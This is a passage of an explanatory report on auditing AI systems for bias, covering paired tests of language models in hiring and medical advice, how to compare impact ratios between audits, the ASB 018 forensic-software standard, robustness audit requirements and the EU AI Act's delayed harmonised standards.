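Vohra and Ravikiran ran a better control, in which the applications differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. The models tied all of these, just as they tied all the applications that differed only in race, so ties are not a special response to race. They may be the right answer to otherwise identical applications, and they don't show how a model would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

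Measurements of recognition can also be misleading. The researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked about its purpose, first as a multiple-choice question and then as an open one.

| What the model had seen | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a bias test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies | 100% | 89% |
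| Disguised test of race | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised set with no racial contrast | 74% | 5% |

The last row shows that the list itself suggests the answer, because there was no racial contrast for the models to notice. The disguise worked, judging by the open question. Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* that making the testing purpose more obvious in prompts changes the measured gender bias.

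### Different signals of the same group

Most of these tests use only a name to signal race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) checked whether other signals produce the same results. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race or gender through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and also used African American dialect to signal race.

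Different lists of names gave almost identical results, but different kinds of signal often didn't. For race, at least two signals gave gaps in clearly opposite directions in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and the same was true for gender. In salary advice, this happened with all three models.

A test with a single signal disagreed with the majority of signals 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because the majority can be wrong and would change if the researchers added other signals. Many of the gaps were also close to zero, so a change in their direction has little practical importance.

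One reason for the disagreement is that models often fail to recognise the user's race from the cues they are given. When asked to guess it, GPT-5.2 identified Black users from an explicit label 99.3 per cent of the time, but from names only 8.6 to 35.6 per cent of the time, depending on the list of names. A null result from names may therefore mean that the model treats the groups alike or that it didn't recognise the group. A model can also produce a gap without identifying the user's race. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in that model than in the other two, so it was apparently responding to the language itself.

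When two versions of a résumé differ in several ways, it is harder to tell which difference caused a gap in the results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for women. Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated salaries 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for the male versions. The researchers then tested the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. Masculine words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter tested, but a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four.

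An auditor who changes an application's wording along with the applicant's gender can't attribute the whole gap in decisions to gender. But an audit that keeps the wording identical would miss any disadvantage that comes from real applications describing women differently.

### Whether the models or the tests differ

Models given the same test can differ, even within one family. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the smaller of two Llama models favoured Black names by 3.0 points and the larger by a negligible 0.2. The five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested hardly differed in how they treated Black and White applicants. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a test in a Japanese setting, four of five models clearly rated female-named candidates higher.

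Running several tests on the same model shows whether the tests give different results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias when they used short hiring prompts that told the models not to discriminate. When they added details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, the same models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, so reading it is no substitute for a paired test.

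Results also depend on which decision is tested. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men, by 1.9 points, but Keita and colleagues found that it estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions. The differences in descriptive words may explain part of this contrast. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) changed only names or pronouns and found the same split among models from 2023 and 2024. The models generally preferred to hire women, yet most offered them less pay.

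Both explanations are partly right. Models differ on the same test, and the direction of a gap in one model can depend on the signal or the decision. Only Lukk's aid appeals clearly support the narrower claim that ranking reverses the result of rating, and only for Asian claimants.

### What to add to an audit

An auditor should test the kind of decision the model will make in use, and at least one other. A model that ranks candidates for recruiters needs a ranking test even if it has passed a rating test. *AgentFairBench* also measures whether agents that can ask for more information ask some groups more often, which can put those applicants at a disadvantage even if the final decisions are equal.

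An audit needs several names per group. Young and Matthews found that one model rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names. The other groups scored on average 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. The auditor should also signal group membership in a second way, report the results for each kind of signal separately, and check that the model recognises the group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) included such a check and also repeated the test with four rewordings of the prompt.

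If the model will compare candidates, the audit needs disguised cases with rotated names and positions. It also needs a control set with no difference between groups, to show how large a gap the procedure produces by itself. Planted gaps show how small a gap the analysis can find. A planted gap should be about as large as the smallest one that would matter, because finding a larger one is weak evidence that the analysis can find smaller ones. Planting a gap in the results checks only the analysis, not whether the model detected the names.

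Repeating identical requests shows how often the model's answer changes when the request does not. *Instability Floors* (2026) explains why comparing that rate with the rate of changes between groups is a weak test. Suppose a model accepts each application from one group 50 per cent of the time and each application from another 60 per cent of the time. Two answers to the same application will differ 50 per cent of the time in the first group and 48 per cent in the second, an average of 49 per cent. Answers to applications from different groups will differ 50 per cent of the time. The difference is only one point, the square of the 10-point gap in acceptance rates (0.1² = 0.01), and could easily go unnoticed. Auditors should therefore compare the acceptance rates directly.

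Auditors should choose the comparisons and the largest acceptable gap before the test. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 17 models, and none was statistically significant after a correction covering the whole study. Six were significant under a milder correction, applied separately to each model setup and outcome, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings than White men or offered them opioids more often. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could exclude differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For the decision to offer an opioid, they could exclude only differences above about 16 percentage points, a limit that a hospital might find too high even if it accepted the one for pain ratings.

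Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) generated everyday scenarios for *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, retried many that showed no significant gap, and kept 506 that did. Because these scenarios were selected for showing a gap, the collection helps an auditor decide what to test but can't show how common discrimination is.

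## Judging whether two audit results can be compared

Two audit results are comparable if any difference between them comes from the systems rather than from how they were audited. The tests of language models show that an audit's design can easily produce a difference by itself. A reader of two finished reports usually can't rerun either audit, so they have to judge comparability from what the auditors published.

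### Seven questions, in order

The purpose of the comparison determines what may differ between the two audits. Someone choosing between two products needs audits that differ only in the product, and someone checking whether a vendor has improved its software needs audits that differ only in the version. Someone checking an auditor's work needs a second audit of the same version. The questions below show whether anything else differs. Their order matters because, if one auditor assessed a model and the other an organisation, the choice of reference group is irrelevant.

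| Question | Example of a mismatch | Can recalculation repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did both auditors assess the same kind of target and name its version? | The software alone, or the software and the recruiters who review its selections | No |
| 2. Did they test the same claim? | Equal selection rates, or equal treatment of qualified applicants | Only if both reports include true outcomes |
| 3. Did their data come from similar populations? | Applicants for office jobs, or for warehouse jobs | Partly, if both reports break down their counts by job |
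| 4. Did they use the same measure, groups, reference group and aggregation? | Lowest rate divided by the largest group's rate, or by the highest rate | Usually, if both reports give counts for every group |
| 5. Did they apply the same threshold? | 0.8, or 0.9 | Yes |
| 6. Did they have the same access? | Outputs only, or outputs and internal records | No, but a reader can set aside findings that only one auditor could have made |
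| 7. Is the difference larger than a rerun would produce? | Ratios of 0.75 and 0.78 from a few hundred people per group | No, it takes more data or more runs |

A mismatch in thresholds is the easiest to fix, since the reader can ignore both verdicts and apply one threshold to both figures. Changing the reference group is almost as easy if a report lists every group's ratio to the largest group. The reader can divide each ratio by the new reference group's ratio, which cancels out the largest group's rate. This doesn't require counts, although the reader still needs them to answer question 7. If the report gives only its lowest ratio, the reader can't change the reference group.

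If one report has separate figures for Chinese and Indian applicants and the other has a single figure for Asian applicants, the comparison has to use the broader group, because a reader can't split the single figure. The lists of groups also need to match, because adding a group can lower the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest but never raise it. An auditor who checks ten groups will therefore tend to report a worse figure than one who checks three, even for the same software.

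Differences in population can make a comparison of audit results misleading even when everything else matches, such as when two employers use the same version of the same software and it treats applicants for each type of job identically at both.

| | Group A selected | Group C selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Warehouse jobs | 30% | 21% | 0.70 |
| Employer 1, where 90% of each group apply for office jobs | 48% | 42.6% | 0.89 |
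| Employer 2, where 10% of each group apply for office jobs | 32% | 23.4% | 0.73 |
| Either employer, reweighted to half office and half warehouse | 40% | 33% | 0.83 |

The two employers' ratios fall on opposite sides of 0.8 only because the employers advertise different jobs. Reweighting both ratios to the same mix of jobs removes the difference, but the reader can do this only if the reports give counts for each type of job. Reweighting also can't correct for differences that neither auditor recorded, such as one employer attracting more experienced applicants.

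Published figures sometimes leave out the information needed to compare two audits. New York's scoring rates, for example, give only the share of each group that scored above the median, so readers can't use them to calculate the impact ratio at an employer's own cut-off.

Fault counts can mislead when auditors have different access. An auditor who has read a company's incident log may report five faults in its product, while an outsider who could only query a rival product reports two. The rival product may have just as many faults. A fair comparison would use only the tests of outputs, which both auditors could have run.

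The evidence needed to answer the last question depends on the audit. If an audit samples prompts or trains models, the auditor can repeat it with new random choices and report how much the result changes. Reporting this variation is one of the nine disclosures that Tomar proposes. If an audit covers last year's hiring decisions, the auditor can't repeat them, but can use the number of applicants to estimate how much the ratio could vary by chance.

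### Two hiring audits

Suppose an employer is choosing between two hiring tools, P and Q. The audit of P reports a lowest ratio of 0.90, and the audit of Q reports 0.78. If the pass mark is 0.8, P passes and Q fails. Both reports publish their counts.

| Group | P: applicants | P: selected | P: rate | Q: applicants | Q: selected | Q: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 800 | 400 | 50% |
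| B | 250 | 120 | 48% | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| C | 300 | 108 | 36% | 400 | 156 | 39% |

Both auditors tested a named version of the software, without the recruiters, on a year of real applications for similar sales jobs. Both tested whether the groups had similar selection rates, and both could see every decision and every applicant's group. But they used different measures. P's auditor divided group C's rate by the largest group's rate (36 / 40 = 0.90), while Q's auditor divided group C's rate by the highest group's rate (39 / 50 = 0.78).

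If the employer uses the highest rate for both audits, P's ratio becomes 36 / 48 = 0.75, so both tools fail and Q has the higher ratio. Q's ratio is 0.78 whether the employer uses the highest rate or the largest group's rate, because group A is the largest group in Q's audit and also has the highest rate. Using the largest group for both audits would therefore leave P with the higher ratio.

Recalculation puts the two results on the same basis, but the employer still has to choose that basis. As with the toolkits, the choice depends on which kind of disadvantage the employer worries about, though New York's law requires the highest rate as the basis.

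The employer then has to ask whether 0.75 and 0.78 really differ. For two audits of different applicants, with ratios *R*₁ and *R*₂, a suitable test statistic is

z = ln(*R*₁ / *R*₂) / √(*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *v* is the sum of (1 − *p*) / *s* for the two groups in each ratio, *p* is a group's selection rate and *s* is the number of people selected from it. For P, *v* is 0.64 / 108 + 0.52 / 120 = 0.0103. For Q, it is 0.61 / 156 + 0.50 / 400 = 0.0052. The result is z = −0.039 / 0.124, or about −0.3, far from the conventional limit of −1.96. If the two tools had the same underlying ratio, a difference at least this large would appear about three quarters of the time.

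The employer therefore has no good evidence that either tool is fairer. Even the original difference between 0.90 and 0.78 would arise by chance about one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 0.75 and 0.78, the auditors would need nearly 80 times as many applicants. Like the earlier significance test, the formula assumes that the auditors named the groups in advance.

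### Favourable measures and empty assurance

P's vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.90, and a customer who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect the 0.75. Outsiders can't tell whether the auditor had a good reason to use the largest group, copied a toolkit's example, or tried several ratios and published the best one.

Trying several measures makes a pass much more likely. Suppose a tool that should fail has a 30 per cent chance of passing on any one measure, and the auditor tries five. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the extra attempts would still help the company. The auditor can prevent this by registering the measure before seeing the data, or by publishing every measure tried.

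The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance. One of its examples is the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission often requires after a company has violated people's privacy. These measure the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law.

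Even a critical audit can mean little. In 2020, auditors of Facebook's civil rights record condemned several of its decisions, but no benchmark defined failure and the company did not have to change. Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

### A standard that all five audits could meet

A shared standard can give empty assurance, even though it is the obvious remedy for both problems. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to help determine whether a suspect's DNA is in a crime-scene sample, which may contain DNA from several people. The software compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, one in which the suspect contributed DNA and one in which someone else did. Each laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published requirements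 for these tests in 2020, in a standard called ASB 018. At least one US court has counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting such evidence.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five test reports on different versions of the program STRmix. The reports came from four laboratories, and the researchers treat them as audits. They found that all five could be read as complying with the standard ASB 018, yet fell short of its aims at every stage of the audit.

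| Stage | Wording of the standard | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Laboratories must "consider" the effect of misjudging how many people contributed to a sample | Two audits measured error rates using the true number, although analysts in another had underestimated it in 25 of 40 five-person samples |
| Expectations | They must "address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | One audit found false negative rates of up to 16 per cent and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", without having defined an acceptable rate |
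| Testing | They must perform "sufficient" studies | One audit tested how much repeated results varied on a single four-person sample, while another used eight samples |
| Judgement | The tests determine the software's "limitations", a term the standard doesn't define | No audit used the failures it found to restrict which types of DNA sample the software could analyse |
| Reporting | It is "incumbent upon" laboratories to keep results that third parties can examine | Reports described the test samples as "varying" and often left out the data needed to check their claims |

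Because the standard separates its requirements for measuring error rates and for changing inputs, a laboratory could also satisfy both without finding out how often a wrong input leads to a wrong answer. It could measure error rates with correct inputs in one experiment, then change the inputs in another without measuring errors.

Complying with the same standard didn't make the reports comparable either. One laboratory measured false positives and false negatives on 30 two-person mixtures, and another measured them on 169. Neither the standard nor the laboratories defined an acceptable result, so a reader can't tell which version of the software did better against the standard.

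The finding that all five reports could comply with ASB 018 depends on a deliberately permissive reading of the standard. Jin and colleagues wanted to know what the wording allows, and an accreditation body might interpret it more strictly. Only one report includes a claim of compliance, and three were finished before the standard existed. All five concern the same program, and the laboratories used a template from its developer, so the reports aren't independent cases. But the three older reports show that a laboratory could satisfy this reading without changing its existing practice.

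Jin and colleagues would require each laboratory to define its own acceptable performance, with no single error limit for all laboratories. Each laboratory would also have to specify which samples it intends to analyse, so that others can check whether the tests covered them. They also want the standard to state who must carry out each task, because several reports suggested that the software's developer had done some or all of the testing. They recommend that people outside the laboratories, including defence lawyers, help write such standards, since laboratories have reasons to prefer flexible wording.

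### Forty-four requirements for robustness audits

A system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. For example, a robustness claim might be that image-recognition software stays above a certain accuracy when the images contain a given amount of random noise. Evidence for that claim doesn't show how accurate the software is on images taken in fog.

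*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, October 2026) lists 44 requirements that a framework for robustness audits should support. For example, an audit should define the claim and the system's boundaries, state the measure and the acceptable result, and record the tool's version and main settings. A report with this information would answer several of the seven questions above.

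The researchers drew 43 of the requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81 per cent were "agree" or "strongly agree", and every requirement had at least 71 per cent support. Two respondents pointed out that audits also need to cover outside suppliers of models, data and services. The researchers added this as the 44th requirement but did not have it rated.

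Support in a survey doesn't show that the requirements work, and Owotogbe and colleagues say they haven't evaluated the requirements in real audits. Respondents rated each requirement separately, so they could endorse all 43 without choosing between them or considering what meeting them would involve. About 40 per cent of respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness.

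Some of the wording also resembles that of ASB 018. For example, test data should "sufficiently cover" relevant populations and operating conditions, which a permissive reader could take to mean very little data. The requirements are meant for people who design audit frameworks, who are supposed to add the detail, but the ASB 018 study shows what can happen if they don't.

### The European standards for the AI Act

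The EU's AI Act relies on standards to turn its general requirements into something a company can follow. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. This presumption applies only once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

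The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC then announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

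Only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in place by 21 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers an organisation's quality management system, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns how a company works. Two companies could both have sound quality management systems and still sell hiring tools with very different impact ratios.

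The draft standard prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias, comes closest to a common fairness yardstick. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists it among the standards under development, along with drafts on cybersecurity, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision. The risk management standard was still a draft for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It refers developers of these models to a code of practice, which doesn't carry the same legal presumption.

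The missing standards were one reason for postponing parts of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the timetable:

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Anyone auditing a hiring tool for the European market has about a year before the high-risk rules apply, but still has no harmonised standard for measuring bias.

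### Should everyone use the same yardstick?

The simplest argument for a common yardstick is that it allows comparison. If a standard had required both auditors to use the highest rate, the employer choosing between P and Q would have seen 0.75 and 0.78 from the start. The German Marshall Fund likewise argues that common approaches make results easier to compare and act on. However, a common measure removes only one possible mismatch. New York's audits all use the same ratio, but differences in their data still make them hard to compare. This is a reason to standardise the data as well as the measure.

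Common yardsticks also help with enforcement, because a regulator can hold a company to a published limit more easily than to a promise of fairness. Critics can reply that a company just above the limit has no reason to improve, and that a certificate may protect it from further questions. ASB 018 supports the concern about certificates, but it failed mainly because its wording was vague, so it is a better reason to write precise standards than to have none.

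A compulsory measure also stops companies from publishing whichever figure looks best. They may respond by making favourable choices elsewhere, such as which applicants to include or whether the law applies to them. Those choices reduce the benefit but don't remove it, because a company that can choose only its data has fewer ways to pass than one that can also choose its measure.

One reason to use several yardsticks is that systems differ. An impact ratio, for example, doesn't measure whether a passport gate recognises people correctly. The German Marshall Fund expects audits to differ even within a sector, and contrasts biometric systems for police with software that detects whether an office is in use. Such differences justify different measures for different kinds of system or levels of risk, but they don't explain why two tools that screen applicants for the same job should report different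 ratios.

A single measure is also easier to game. P's vendor could pass the 0.8 threshold by rejecting eight more people from group B. That group's selection rate would fall from 48 to 44.8 per cent and P's ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, but nobody in group C would be better off. An auditor who also checked how many qualified people the software rejected might notice this. But extra measures help only if the auditor has to publish them all, because a company that can choose among them has more ways to pass. A regulator cannot simply require a pass on every measure either, because some of them conflict when base rates differ.

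The hardest objection is that a measure of bias depends on a judgement about which harm matters most. People disagree about whether it is worse to detain someone who wouldn't have reoffended or to release someone who will, and technical expertise doesn't settle the question. A standards committee that chose one measure would be making that judgement for everyone.

That makes it important for the committee writing the AI Act's standards to be open. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, concerned access to the committee's papers and to information about its experts' affiliations. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more transparency in how the standards are developed.

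However, if a law leaves the measure open, the company under audit or the auditor it pays usually makes that judgement instead. A legislature can at least choose in public, and people who disagree can calculate another measure if the auditor publishes the underlying counts.

### A common core of published counts

A middle course would require auditors of a given type of system to publish the same basic counts, and let them add measures that suit the case. Owotogbe and colleagues' requirements are consistent with this approach. One is to use standardised measures where they exist, and another is to use tests and thresholds that suit the field. Nine of their respondents raised the need to balance standardisation with flexibility. The table shows what the basic counts might include.

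| Type of audit | Common core | Further measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring or lending software | Applicants and selections in each group, including people whose group is unknown | Error rates, if true outcomes exist; results at other cut-offs |
| Face matching | Comparisons and errors of each type in each group, at the threshold in use | Gini coefficient; highest rate over the geometric mean |
| Content moderation | Posts sampled, violations found and removals checked, with the sampling method | Prevalence by views; results by language |
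| Language model safety | Prompts, attempts per prompt, and harmful answers and refusals for each prompt | Severity scores; results with and without a hint that it is a test |
| Organisation | Finding on each criterion, with the type of evidence | Overall grade or level of assurance |

Each report would also state the version tested, the dates of the data, the rule for excluding people, the threshold and the auditor's access. Readers could then answer most of the seven questions themselves. They could also catch mistakes, as readers of ProPublica's COMPAS data did.

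Published counts can be wrong, as the conflicting totals from social media platforms show, so the auditor has to check them against the original records. They can also reveal private information. If three people from a small group applied and the software rejected all three, anyone who knows that one of them applied also learns that the person was rejected. The auditor would have to merge such groups with others or withhold their counts, and disclose having done so. Either choice makes discrimination against these groups harder to detect.

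Counts are least useful for audits of organisations. Two auditors may both find that a company meets 12 of 14 criteria, but the count doesn't show whether a missing requirement is a training record or the authority to stop a dangerous product. Readers need the individual findings, and even those are comparable only if the auditors interpreted the criteria the same way.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Owotogbe and colleagues tested such a common core. A regulator could do so quite cheaply by giving several analysts the same pairs of audit reports, but including the counts for only some of the analysts. If the analysts with counts agreed more often about which results were comparable, and spotted more of the mismatches the regulator had planted, the extra disclosure would be worth requiring.
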